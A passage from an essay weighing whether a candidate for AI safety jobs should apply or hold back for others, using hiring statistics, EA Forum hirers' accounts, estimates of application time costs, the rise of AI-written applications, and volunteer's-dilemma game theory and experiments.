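Ruth also can't tell from these correlations whether she has rated herself too low. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation could be perfect and everyone would still be wrong. Zell and Krizan make this point, and think overrating may be the more common error. Dunning, Heath and Suls (2004), in *Flawed Self-Assessment*, also say that people overrate themselves, and that others sometimes predict a person's performance more accurately than the person does.

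### The top two out of a hundred

An employer can be good at finding strong candidates and still be poor at choosing between the top two. Suppose 100 people apply and their scores are normally distributed. On average, the best score will be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second-best 2.15. If scores correlate with job performance at 0.4, the winner should perform 1.00 standard deviations above the average applicant (0.4 × 2.51) and the runner-up 0.86, a difference of about 0.14.

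The commenter would have considered any offer a fluke. On these figures, that is partly right, because about three-fifths of the winner's lead of 2.51 standard deviations is unlikely to show up in her work. The remaining 1.00 still puts her ahead of about five in six applicants. A candidate would learn almost nothing from a rejection, though. The 99 people who don't get the job are on average only 0.01 standard deviations worse than the whole pool, because they make up nearly all of it. Michael and Akash also say, without the arithmetic, that one rejection is little evidence about your fit for a kind of work and an offer is a decent amount.

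The example also gives some support to people who hold back. If the winner is only 0.14 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up on average, the employer picks the better of the two about 54% of the time. If each standard deviation of performance is worth 30% of the average applicant's output, and the average applicant produces 100, the winner produces 130 and the runner-up 126, a gap of about 3%. The commenter's guess of 5% was reasonable.

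But it is hard to justify the fear of doing harm when the gap is that small. Ruth might answer that she knows something about herself that the employer doesn't. Suppose she rates herself one standard deviation below the average applicant, that ratings like hers correlate with performance at 0.3, and that her errors are unrelated to the employer's. If the employer ranks her first, the best estimate from both judgements puts her 0.67 standard deviations above average. She would be a good hire, but 0.19 below the runner-up. Self-doubt can therefore reverse so narrow a result, which is a better argument for holding back than the one Ruth used.

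But it depends on her doubts resting on something the employer doesn't know, and they mostly don't. If she worries because she lacks one of the listed requirements, the employer has seen the gap on her CV and ranked her first anyway, so she would be counting it twice. If she knows of a weakness the process missed, she can mention it in the interview and let the employer compare it with other candidates' weaknesses. If she says nothing and gets the job, the expected loss on the assumptions above is about 5% of one person's output.

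The size of the applicant pool matters less than it might seem. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Hiring*, probably the same person who made the case for holding back, supposed that jobs with no other applicants are safe to take. Jobs with hundreds of good applicants would be safe too, because nobody is likely to come first among hundreds by chance, and the dangerous jobs would be those in between. The table shows a test of this idea, assuming a validity of 0.4 and normally distributed scores.

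| Applicants | Winner's expected performance above the average applicant | Winner's expected lead over the runner-up | Chance the runner-up would have been better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 46% |

The commenter was right that the winner of a big round is probably very good, but so is the runner-up, and the winner's lead shrinks as the pool grows. The middle-sized pool isn't especially risky. In all three pools, the chance of displacing someone better is a little under half and the expected gap is small.

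The bell curve is the weakest assumption here. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) examines how quickly an extra application loses value as the pool grows, and the answer depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants. If a few people are many times better than the rest, the first and second choices can be far apart even in an enormous pool. People who believe this often cite scientists' citations or the fortunes of start-up founders, most of which go to a few people. Todd and Max Daniel, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reviewed the research informally for 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). Todd thinks such differences can be very important but that people often exaggerate them.

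The spread in people's eventual performance overstates how much better an employer can expect the winner to be, because the employer can foresee only part of it. Suppose that each standard deviation of performance multiplies a person's output by ten, which is an extreme assumption. The winner's average lead of 0.14 standard deviations then makes her expected output about 40% higher than the runner-up's. That is much more than 3%, but far less than a tenfold difference.

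### What hirers say about the gap

People with long experience of hiring disagree about this. In November 2023, commenters on an EA Forum post about donations, *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, discussed how much an employer loses when its first choice says no. One of them, ElliotJDavies, guessed that at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's community and events, the first and second choices would be "indistinguishable" for most roles most of the time.

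CEA's main recruiter, who posts as Cait_Lion and had worked on its hiring for more than six years, could not remember any case like that. The gap between the top candidate and the next was very often large, and CEA's current guess was that the top candidate might have twice the impact. In many rounds the gap was so large that CEA hired nobody, and work it thought important didn't happen. Rounds with two equally exciting candidates were rare. Amy Labenz, a hiring manager at CEA, agreed. When she took on two roles in 2015, one of the hiring managers told her that the post would have stayed empty if she had refused, though Labenz added that the pool had changed since then.

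Abraham Rowe, who hired mostly operations staff for Rethink Priorities, usually ended hiring rounds for non-senior roles with several people who all seemed good, and made "a pretty arbitrary choice" between them on fairly weak evidence. He guessed that about 15 of the last 20 or so roles he filled had another candidate worth hiring. Peter Wildeford, also of Rethink Priorities, had filled posts that same year in which the first choice was far ahead, so experiences differed even within one organisation.

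Some of this comes from what the jobs require. Rowe suggested that CEA screens much harder for shared values and cultural fit, and Labenz said that her team needed an unusual mix of skills, including familiarity with effective altruism. Requirements like these can shrink a pool of a hundred candidates to three, and the gaps between candidates are bigger in small pools.

Even so, "twice as impactful" is probably an overestimate. With a validity of 0.4 and the average lead over the runner-up in a pool of a hundred, the winner would be twice as good only if each standard deviation of performance multiplied output more than a hundredfold. Either CEA's top candidates are much further ahead than that, which is possible, or some of their lead is luck that the recruiter mistook for skill.

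Nobody can check either account against results. As ElliotJDavies pointed out, an employer never deliberately hires its second choice, so it never learns whether it ranked the two correctly. Rowe agreed, and was certain that many organisations had hired someone who looked far better than the alternative but turned out to have major performance problems.

The exchange also has little to do with AI safety research. One participant supposed that in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the second choice might be only a tenth as good as the first, but gave no evidence. Rowe later worked on several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations. In November 2025 he reported in *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* that each role draws hundreds or thousands of candidates and that employers are still often unhappy with the options they have.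 A large number of applicants is therefore weak evidence that the next candidate is as good as you. Rowe's earlier count of fifteen roles out of twenty gives a rough value of 0.75 for p, the chance that the employer would fill the post without you. This is close to the 0.8 in the starting case.

### What the employer can't see

Even an employer who judged performance perfectly would be comparing only V with R, your work in the job with the runner-up's. Employers usually know little about A and E, the value of what you and the runner-up would each do otherwise. If the employer is certain to fill the post, the world is better off if you take it when V − A is larger than R − E. In the starting case both differences are 50, but the employer prefers you by 10. If your other work is worth 70, you add only 30 by taking the job, and the employer still prefers you by 10.

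This blind spot is more serious because the gap between the winner and the runner-up is narrow. If the winner would produce 130 in the job and the runner-up 126, a difference of 5 in what they would do elsewhere would outweigh that gap. The commenter was therefore right to consider what candidates would do elsewhere. But while candidates know their own alternatives better than any employer does, they know no more than the employer about the runner-up's. Ruth's alternative is the payments company, which gives her no reason to think the employer would be wrong to prefer her.

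Employers also hire for their own benefit. A non-profit that wants to hire Ruth has no particular reason to work out whether she would do more good at a government institute, and its staff probably think their own work is more important.

One proposal in effective altruism is that employers who want to do good should consider what candidates would do if they weren't hired. Suppose a charity evaluator is choosing between two analysts, one who would otherwise become a management consultant and one who would do a lot of good anywhere. Hiring the first adds nearly the whole value of her work, while hiring the second adds only the difference between the good she would do there and the good she would do elsewhere. On this view, the evaluator should hire the second only if she is better at the job by more than the value of the work she would give up. The person who proposed this expected it to change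 very few hiring decisions, partly because many employers have no second candidate worth hiring.

Others replied that people who share an organisation's aims are often better at the work itself, particularly where managers can't easily check it. An analyst who doesn't care about the outcome might leave out a finding that makes three months of her own work irrelevant. A grantmaker has many chances to favour friends. If so, the committed candidate's advantage in the job may be larger than it appears in a work test, and it may make up for what she gives up elsewhere.

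Employers seem rarely, if ever, to reject people because they might do more good in another job. Someone who had been close to several such organisations had never heard them discuss it, and suggested some reasons. Organisations tend to overestimate their own importance relative to others. They would rather tell an applicant that another job might be more valuable and let her choose, since she may have good reasons they don't know about. Turning her down for the sake of the wider world feels wrong, as lying does, and might be illegal. It could also be cruel if every employer but one refused her to push her into a job she dreaded. Recommending good applicants to other organisations has none of these drawbacks, and the same person had seen it happen.

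Employers would also have to rely on what applicants told them about their other plans. Under the formula, the easiest person to justify hiring is someone who would otherwise do harm, so an employer who followed it would favour a researcher who threatened to go and build more powerful AI over one who would carry on with safety work unpaid. Applicants would soon learn to make their other plans sound worse.

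The commenter on *Hiring* described a scheme that works in the opposite direction. Applicants would set aside a large sum and promise to donate it as the employers wished if every employer rejected them. They would also promise to keep applying for a year and to stay out of work that makes AI more powerful. An employer could then turn them down without worrying about what they would do next. The commenter could not afford a sum large enough to be more than a tie-breaker, and someone replied that at least one organisation would choose a very good candidate over much more than $500,000.

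## What does it cost when everyone applies?

If an employer can compare candidates better than they can compare themselves, the simplest policy is for everyone to apply. Michael and Akash recommend roughly this, because a first application takes little time. They estimate 30 to 120 minutes, and a candidate can easily spend longer than that agonising over whether to apply. If she applies and the employer sends her a work test, she can decide then whether to do it. She doesn't need to decide whether she wants the job until she has an offer or faces a test that would take many hours.

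They suggest that job seekers set a rough standard that only the best twenty or so openings of the year would meet, apply to anything that probably meets it, and stop well short of fifty applications. Applying can help even without an offer. A work test is good practice and brings the candidate to the attention of people who may be hiring again later. Aird's two offers in 2019 came from about twenty applications. Both were for jobs he had not expected to suit him, and one employer changed the job to fit him. Some organisations that had turned him down quickly later asked him to apply for more senior posts.

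Aird also guessed that employers would be glad to hear from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting an offer, because marking a two-hour work test takes them only about ten minutes. These are one practitioner's estimates, offered without data. Someone who only just meets both conditions has a 0.2% chance of becoming a great hire, so an employer would need about 500 such applicants to get one. Reading 500 forms at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. That is a small amount of time to spend finding an excellent colleague who stays for years, provided that the employer can still pick her out.

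### The flooding objection

A reader of Michael and Akash's post thought it was right for most people but worried that some would take it too far and waste the time of employers doing important work by flooding them with applications. The reader suggested researching each employer for at least 15 minutes before applying. Aird replied that this warning contained a little truth but would mislead more people than it helped. An employer with a good process can reject a hopeless application very quickly. A good candidate who might later withdraw is still worth assessing, since even a 75% chance that she'll say no still leaves a quarter of her application's expected value.

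The reader then made a better version of the objection, which Aird's reply doesn't answer. Weak applications take up an employer's time, but their effect on strong applications matters more. An employer with a large pile has less time for each application and has to cut more harshly, so it rejects some good people by mistake. Candidates can therefore help by not applying when they know something decisive that neither a CV nor a work test would show. The reader's example was someone who almost certainly couldn't accept a job in that field or at that organisation.

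There is a little evidence that early cuts are unreliable. In *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, published results from hiring for two posts, one in research and one in operations. Among the handful of research candidates who took the work test, first-stage scores had almost no correlation with test scores (−0.06). For the operations post, the correlation was 0.57. The samples are far too small to settle anything, but an employer who rejects many applicants on a first form may be choosing partly at random.

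Holding back makes sense when a candidate knows something decisive that the employer doesn't, but this exception is narrow. If Ruth could never move to the city where the non-profit works, and the job had to be done there, she'd save everyone time by not applying. Her actual reason is a guess about two acquaintances, so the exception doesn't cover it. Even practical obstacles are often less firm than they look. Aird advises people not to rule themselves out over a start date, because employers sometimes wait for someone they want.

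### Applications in 2026

Aird's reply relied on bad applications being easy to spot. That was reasonable in 2022, but a language model can now write a polished CV for any job advertisement in seconds.

The clearest accounts of the effects come from general technology companies. Orosz (2026), in *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, collected the experiences of more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers. Mike Julian, who runs DuckBill Group, said it receives about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two are relevant. He has mostly stopped looking at them seriously, and said he would almost certainly miss a great one. All his recent hires came through contacts or his company's own approaches on LinkedIn. A manager in Berlin found almost every CV impressive, but the candidates did not live up to them in conversation. But a head of engineering in Seattle received 800 applications for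 one post in three months from people with solid skills and experience at large companies.

*If You're a Real Person Looking for a Job* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a technology publication that advertised for a remote software engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. According to Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026), the payroll company Deel received 1.3 million applications last year and hired 2,900 people, about one in 450. Reading them all at five minutes each would have taken 60 people a year. Deel used AI for the first round of screening and expects nearly twice as many applications this year.

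AI safety employers report hundreds of applications for a post. One organisation told interviewers in 2026 that it had 670 for a single special projects job. One interviewee put the time spent on each CV at 30 seconds, though a separate account gives about five minutes per candidate. GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, said in its *Hiring Manager* advertisement that selection was taking up more and more resources and that it was short of capacity to vet people. It was running three or four hiring rounds at once. Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop Applications*, reported more than 700 applications for the first cohort of a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety. The organisers expanded the programme and still had no room for some of their top candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) mentions a few fellowships that attract thousands of applications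 per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each.

AI-written applications have reached this field too. One recruiter described applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs during a call. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But employers here still seem to read applications, and GovAI responded to the pressure by looking for someone who could improve its hiring without lowering its standards. So the advice to apply is safer in AI safety than in general software.

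Applications are also spread unevenly across jobs. Someone who hired for 80,000 Hours recalled a record of around 500 applicants for one of its own posts, but guessed that many of the 715 jobs then on its job board got few or no applications from readers of the EA Forum. Ruth may be imagining a crowd of applicants that the non-profit doesn't have and would be delighted to get.

Where there really are too many applicants, her staying away does very little to reduce the number. People who send machine-written CVs in bulk won't stop out of consideration for the employer. If candidates with scruples hold back, the average application gets worse, and employers have more reason to hire through people they know, as Julian did. That would hurt outsiders like Ruth most. The number of applications is a good reason not to send out fifty generic ones, and to write to someone at the organisation as well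 as filling in the form, but it isn't much of a reason for a serious candidate not to apply.

### What applicants pay

Aird's estimate of 30 to 120 minutes covers only the first form, and even that may be too low. Amber Dawn, an EA Forum user, complained that employers who estimate 10, 20 or 30 minutes are often wildly wrong, and that any form requiring original writing takes at least an hour. Another applicant reported spending two to eight times as long as the advertisements suggested. Someone who had just helped run a hiring round for the charity Giving What We Can agreed that the charity's estimate of 20 to 60 minutes was probably too low.

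Part of the problem is that candidates are competing with each other. Amber Dawn would happily stop after half an hour if she knew that everyone else would. She doesn't know that, so she polishes her answers for fear of looking worse than people who took all evening, and they do the same. The employer probably learns little more from the extra hours.

Later stages take much more time. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published by early 2019, lists the hours that one applicant, who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, spent on each of 20 applications. None led to an offer, and together they took 298 hours, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work. The median application took 10 hours, but two-day work trials and long tests raised the average to 15. The applicant guessed that searching for jobs and deciding which to apply for would have roughly doubled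 the total. Employers paid for the applicant's time in only four of the 20 cases.

This candidate was strong and kept reaching later stages, so the figures are probably higher than most people's. Applicants also sometimes spend more time than they need to. Another applicant replied that they had recorded 44 hours on one application, nearly all of it on a work sample far longer than anyone had asked for. Still, a candidate who plans to spend about an hour on each of twenty applications, and does well, could end up spending ten times as long. The advice to treat each stage as a separate decision helps only if she sometimes decides to stop. One of Aird's readers found that hard because she disliked disappointing people who had already spent time on her.

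Most of these hours go into applications that are rejected. CEA hired about 1.9% of the people who applied in its seven main rounds between January 2021 and April 2022. At that rate, an average candidate who applies twenty times has about a one in three chance of getting at least one offer. If every round had 300 applicants for one post, the chance would be about one in fifteen.

Job hunting can be very distressing. *Thank You For Your Time*, published in July 2024, reports on a survey of 91 people looking for jobs in or around effective altruism, 19 of whom were also interviewed. Of the 84 who described their feelings about the search, 75 mentioned stress, frustration, hopelessness or something similar. Many interviewees resented spending hours on a work test and never learning why they had failed. Unhappy job seekers may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison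 group, so it can't show that these employers are worse than others.

The medical graduate felt the movement was telling applicants "we meant capable people. Not you", while accepting that nobody had said so. One mid-career professional who broadly followed Aird's advice burnt out halfway through and went to volunteer instead. Persistence sometimes works, as it did for another applicant who described a similar run of failures in *On failing to get EA jobs* (April 2024), then added two months later that they had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. But anyone whose confidence or savings are running low should take the risk of discouragement and burnout seriously, and twenty applications a year is a poor target for them.

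### A round with 300 applicants

The table estimates the hours needed to fill one post. It assumes that the employer tests one applicant in five, interviews 15 people and gives three of them a 20-hour work trial, which is CEA's central estimate for a trial. For applicants, the form takes 90 minutes, the work test takes three hours including preparation, and an interview takes two hours. For staff, reading a form takes five minutes, and two people spend ten minutes each on every test. Each interviewee takes two hours of staff time, and each trial takes 15. Staff spend another 80 hours on planning, emails, reference checks and the final decision.

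| Stage | People | Applicants' hours | Employer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 300 | 450 | 25 |
| Work test | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| Interviews | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Work trial | 3 | 60 | 45 |
| Everything else | – | – | 80 |
| **Total** | | **720** | **200** |

The total is 920 hours, or 23 working weeks, and unsuccessful applicants put in about 690 of them. The estimate of the employer's hours may be too low. EAF spent about 400 hours on a round with only 66 applicants, though it was filling two posts and designing its process from scratch, and it expected to need about 250 next time.

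Suppose that 600 people apply instead and the employer still tests 60. The employer spends only 25 more hours in total, while applicants spend 450 more. An extra form takes Ruth 90 minutes and the non-profit five, so she needn't worry much about wasting the employer's time. If the employer refuses to spend the extra 25 hours, each form gets half as much attention and the harm comes from mistakes, as Aird's critic feared. The time it takes to apply is the one natural limit on the number of applications, and AI removes it. An applicant who lets a language model write the form spends a few minutes on it, no more than the person who has to read it.

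Whether an application is worth the time depends on what the candidate would add. In the earlier calculation, Ruth's work in the job was worth 100, and her taking it added 60. If the job lasts two years of 1,800 hours, her taking it adds about 2,160 hours of safety work. A 1 in 300 chance of that is worth 7.2 hours, three times the 2.4 hours that the average applicant puts into the round. For someone already doing useful work, taking the job might add only 10, which makes the expected benefit 1.2 hours, half of what she puts in. Unless her chances are much better than average or she wants the practice, she can reasonably skip the application to save her own time, whether or not somebody else deserves the job more.

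The same kind of calculation came up in the thread under Amber Dawn's complaint. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, had extended a deadline when it already had about 3,000 applicants. One of them reckoned that about 150 more people would have to apply to change who got one of the 20 places, and that their time would cost $3,000 in total even at $20 each. Someone replied that a new charity could easily be worth $100,000 or more, and that only about 300 of the 3,000 applicants had been relevant. Both are probably right. The extension was a good deal overall, but it came at the expense of the unsuccessful applicants' time.

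### Ways to reduce the cost

Shortening the first form would save the most time. In the example above, cutting it from 90 minutes to 30 would save applicants 300 hours. EAF asked 13 long questions and decided that three to five would be enough next time. *On failing to get EA jobs* includes a proposal that employers start with short forms and ask for more time only as a candidate's chances improve. One of Aird's readers was more concerned about the scope of the questions than the time they took, and had delayed applying to Aird's own organisation because they had no view on how best to spend $10 million to improve the long-term future. But short forms are also easier to fill in by machine and give the employer less to judge.

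A timer would stop candidates from competing to spend the most time on a test. One applicant to Rethink Priorities admitted spending about four hours on a test with a two-hour limit and passing. The applicant then felt guilty, kept to the limit in the next round and failed. Peter Wildeford replied that the organisation had once tried a timer, but it forced people to finish in one sitting, which they found stressful. Rethink Priorities now asks applicants to promise to be honest, and tries out its tests beforehand to check that the time limits are realistic.

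Job seekers interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* suggested that employers stop accepting applications after the first 100. This would limit the time everyone spends, but it would favor automated applicants, who are the fastest. At the rate in Wilkins's example, the first 100 applications would arrive in about three hours.

Joint recruitment could save far more time. If the same 300 people want five similar posts, they spend 2,250 hours on five forms and only 450 on one. The US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship worked this way, with a single assessment that every federal agency recognised. Someone announced a "Big EA Hiring Round" on the EA Forum in March 2022, a proposal for a common application form followed in May, and people were still asking for joint rounds in AI safety in 2026. The main danger is that one bad judgement would shut a candidate out of five jobs.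 Separate rounds give her five chances with five sets of judges, who may want different things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that two research fellowships, Astra and MATS, look alike but may have different admission criteria.

Sharing the names of people who nearly succeeded keeps those separate chances and still saves work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes a shared database of promising candidates whom one employer has rejected, and suggests that programmes let each other's near misses skip the first form and go straight to an interview. Application forms often already have a box where candidates can agree to have their details shared. Sharing would help people like the top candidates whom the Lateral Workshop had no room for.

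This would also weaken the case for holding back, because it improves what the runner-up does next. In the starting case from the earlier table, her work elsewhere was worth 40 and your taking the job added 10. If a referral raises the value of her other work to 60, your taking the job adds 26. The employer knows who came second and can send her name to someone else in a few minutes. Ruth doesn't know who the runner-up is, so she can't help her by not applying.

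## What happens when many candidates hold back without knowing about each other?

Ruth decided not to apply because she expected other people to. In the formula for the gain from taking the job, p is the chance that the employer fills the post without you. It depends on the employer and on how many other candidates apply, and some of them may reason as Ruth did.

Suppose that Imran, one of Ruth's two acquaintances, would be exactly as good at the job as she would, and that only one other engineer wants it. Ruth's or Imran's work there would be worth 100, the third engineer's would be worth 70, and none of them would do anything for AI safety elsewhere. If Imran applies, the non-profit gets work worth 100 whether or not Ruth does. If he doesn't, Ruth's application adds 30, or 100 if the non-profit would rather hire nobody than the third engineer. Imran is in the same position. If each leaves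 the post to the other, the non-profit can only hire the third engineer or nobody.

Neither Ruth nor Imran will notice the problem by calculating their own counterfactual impact. By that measure, each adds nothing, because the other would do the job equally well. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, a 2016 article since replaced by a longer one, mentions cases like this, where each person would have done the work anyway and so neither gets any credit. Yet the difference between both applying and neither applying is at least 30.

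Staying out makes sense for Ruth only if she is almost certain that Imran will apply. Over a two-year job, those 30 units are worth 1,080 hours of her work. The first form takes her 90 minutes, so, counting only her time, she should fill it in unless she is more than 99.8% sure that he will apply. Even if she counts all 26.5 hours of a process that ends in a work trial, she has to be about 97.5% sure to stay out.

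### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of problem as a simple game. Each of n people decides, without talking to the others, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit b; otherwise nobody gets anything. Each volunteer gives up c, which is smaller than b. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, give the example of a barbecue where somebody has to bring a corkscrew.

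An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The game has n equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers. But if the players are all alike and can't talk, they can't settle who that person is. The usual solution is therefore a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone volunteers with the same probability, x.

To find x, compare the two choices. If you volunteer, you get b − c for certain. If you don't, you get b unless the other n − 1 people all stay out too, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(n−1). You would leave the choice to chance only if both options were equally good:

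b − c = b − b × (1 − x)^(n−1)

So (1 − x)^(n−1) = c/b, and each person stays out with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay out is that number to the power n:

Chance that nobody volunteers = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group but never exceeds c/b, where c is what a volunteer gives up and b is what each person gains if somebody volunteers. People are willing to leave their choice to chance only if the chance that everybody else stays out equals c/b, whatever the group's size. The chance that nobody volunteers is c/b multiplied by your own chance of staying out, which grows with the group.

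The chance to free-ride makes nobody better off, because everyone's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if they had volunteered for certain.

In this game, every volunteer bears the cost. Hiring is closer to a version in Bergstrom (2012), *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, where many people can offer but the group selects only one of them to do the job. Bergstrom shows that the chance that nobody offers still rises with the size of the group. The table shows both versions when the cost is a tenth of the benefit.

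| People who could volunteer | Chance that each does, if all volunteers pay | Chance that nobody does, if all volunteers pay | Chance that nobody does, if only the chosen one pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

With two candidates, someone almost always volunteers. With a hundred, nobody volunteers about one time in ten, even though each candidate can be right that someone else probably will.

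### Where hiring differs from the game

The players weigh the cost against their own benefit, but candidates who want the work done, whoever does it, would weigh it against the whole value of the post. In the earlier example of a round with 300 applicants, the average applicant spent 2.4 hours, and Ruth taking the job was worth 2,160 hours of safety work. That makes c/b about 0.001, so the chance that nobody applies is at most about 0.1%, however many candidates there are.

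Candidates like these also have little reason to worry about the useful work that whoever takes the job gives up elsewhere. That loss is the same whichever of two identical candidates the employer picks, so an extra application doesn't add to it. The dilemma is stronger when the job requires a personal sacrifice, such as a large pay cut or a move away from her family, because then the candidate would rather somebody else took the job.

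Many people also want the job for its salary, interesting work and colleagues who share their concerns, whereas no one wants to search the house for a corkscrew. An employer who gets no applications can advertise again or approach people directly. Employers also benefit from having more than one applicant, because they can choose the best.

For these reasons, most AI safety jobs are unlikely to end up with no applicants. An employer with hundreds of applications will still have people to choose from if Ruth doesn't apply. The danger is more realistic for a job that only a handful of people could do, since a few of them holding back could leave nobody.

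### What people do in experiments

Experiments support only half of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith had groups of different sizes play the game in the lab. As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups got at least one volunteer more often, although the theory predicts the opposite. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random, so somebody in a large group is likely to volunteer even if it isn't quite in their interest. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern across the experimental research.

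*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a field experiment that found even less sign of the problem. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech, then asked each of them to rate another 30. If at least one person in a team agreed, everyone in it got an extra 90 cents. Between 51% and 55% agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

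The workers did care about the bonus. Among those whose bonus depended only on their own choice, 68% agreed to continue, compared with 27% of those who got no bonus. When the researchers told workers that their extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus, workers in larger teams did volunteer less. Believing the work mattered seems to have made people pay less attention to how many others could do it. That should be reassuring about AI safety, where most candidates think the work matters a great deal.

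These workers also overestimated how much depended on them. In the two larger teams, another volunteer was practically certain, but their average estimate of that chance was about 70%. Those who thought another volunteer was more likely were also more willing to volunteer, perhaps because they didn't want to look selfish. Ruth, by contrast, stays out because she is confident that someone else will fill the job.

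Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, tested for this by giving $10 to everyone in a group except one member. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4, depending on the version, so that this member would end up with as much as the giver. Only the first to volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, which made sense only if they wanted to be the giver. Another 15% to 38% seemed willing to give only as a last resort.

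If 15% of candidates are eager, a group of ten has about a one in five chance of containing none of them, and a group of thirty has less than a 1% chance. So the eager candidates are usually enough to fill a post. But if the last-resort candidates hold back, the employer can choose only from the eager ones, who aren't necessarily good at the job.

Some people in the experiment also volunteered neither at once nor at the last moment. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that some of them wanted to give but were reluctant to crowd out somebody more eager. They didn't test this explanation, but the motive closely resembles that of the commenter who argued for leaving jobs to people who needed them more.

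Candidates usually don't know how many others there are, which in theory makes them more likely to volunteer. Hillenbrand and Winter compared groups of exactly three people with groups that had an equal chance of containing one, three or five. The average size is the same, but in the second case each person might be alone. When volunteering costs 40% of the benefit, the predicted rate rises from 36% to 58%. In the experiment, people also volunteered more often when the group size was uncertain.

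Uncertainty also rules out equilibria in which one particular person volunteers and the rest rely on her, because she might not be at the barbecue. Ruth is in effect relying on her two acquaintances in this way, without knowing whether they are looking for work.

### What holding back does to the pool

For a post with plenty of applicants, holding back matters mainly because it changes who the employer can choose from. The table shows this effect, with performance measured in standard deviations above the average of the original pool. The third column gives the best candidate left, whom an employer with perfect judgement would hire. The last column gives the expected performance of the person hired if the employer's scores correlate with performance at 0.4, as in the earlier examples.

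| Possible applicants | Who holds back | Best candidate left | Person hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nobody | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 100 | Half, at random | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| 100 | The ten who would perform best | 1.25 | about 0.4 |
| 100 | The half who rate themselves lowest | 2.41 | 1.07 |
| 10 | Nobody | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 10 | Half, at random | 1.16 | 0.47 |

Random withdrawal from a large pool does very little damage. If each standard deviation is worth 30% of an average applicant's output, halving a pool of 100 applicants loses about 110 hours of an average applicant's work over a two-year job. It also saves 50 people 90 minutes each on the form, or 75 hours in total, so the net loss is about 35 hours. When half of ten applicants withdraw, the loss is about 160 hours and the saving is less than eight.

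Selective withdrawal is much worse. If the ten best people stay away, the employer loses about 640 hours of work and applicants save 15 hours. Each of the remaining 90 people's applications then matters more than usual, but they have no way of knowing it.

If other good people hold back, the runner-up is weaker and the employer is more likely to hire nobody. With a runner-up worth 70 instead of 90 and a p of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the gain from taking the job rises from 10 in the starting case to 35. A candidate who suspects that others are holding back therefore has a stronger reason to apply.

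### When staying out helps the group

The fourth row of the table is the best case for self-screening. If people's self-ratings correlate with their performance at 0.26, Zell and Krizan's figure for vocational skills, and the half who rate themselves lowest stay out, the employer hires someone slightly better than if everyone had applied (1.07 against 1.00). The 50 people who stay out also avoid the work of applying.

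Holding back improves the hire here only because the employer's judgement is poor. An employer with perfect judgement would do worse, since some people who rate themselves low are excellent. An employer who often picks the wrong person benefits when weak candidates drop out first for whatever reason, including self-doubt.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) studied a similar choice in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, which examines why people might sensibly abstain even when voting takes no time or effort. Suppose two people vote on which of two research proposals to fund, and a coin toss breaks ties. One has read both proposals and knows which is better, and the other has read neither. If the uninformed voter guesses, half the time she picks the better proposal, and half the time she picks the worse one and creates a tie. The better proposal therefore wins 75% of the time if she guesses and always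 wins if she abstains.

*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents* (McLennan, 1998) proves a more general result about games in which everyone wants the same outcome. Any combination of choices that gives the group its best possible result is an equilibrium, because no one can improve on that result by acting differently. The best single rule for everyone to follow is also an equilibrium. So if "apply only if you think you are in the top half" is the best such rule for AI safety candidates, it is also the best rule for each of them while the others follow it.

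Neither paper is about hiring, so applying them to it is an argument by analogy, with no hiring data behind it. The analogy is weak in several ways. Votes count equally, while an employer gives a weak application less weight than a strong one. The uninformed voter knows that she hasn't read the proposals, but Ruth doesn't know that she is worse than the other applicants. The voter's ballot matters only when it cancels out the vote of someone who knows better, or when nobody informed has voted. Ruth's application matters mainly if an employer ranks her first, which is evidence of her ability.

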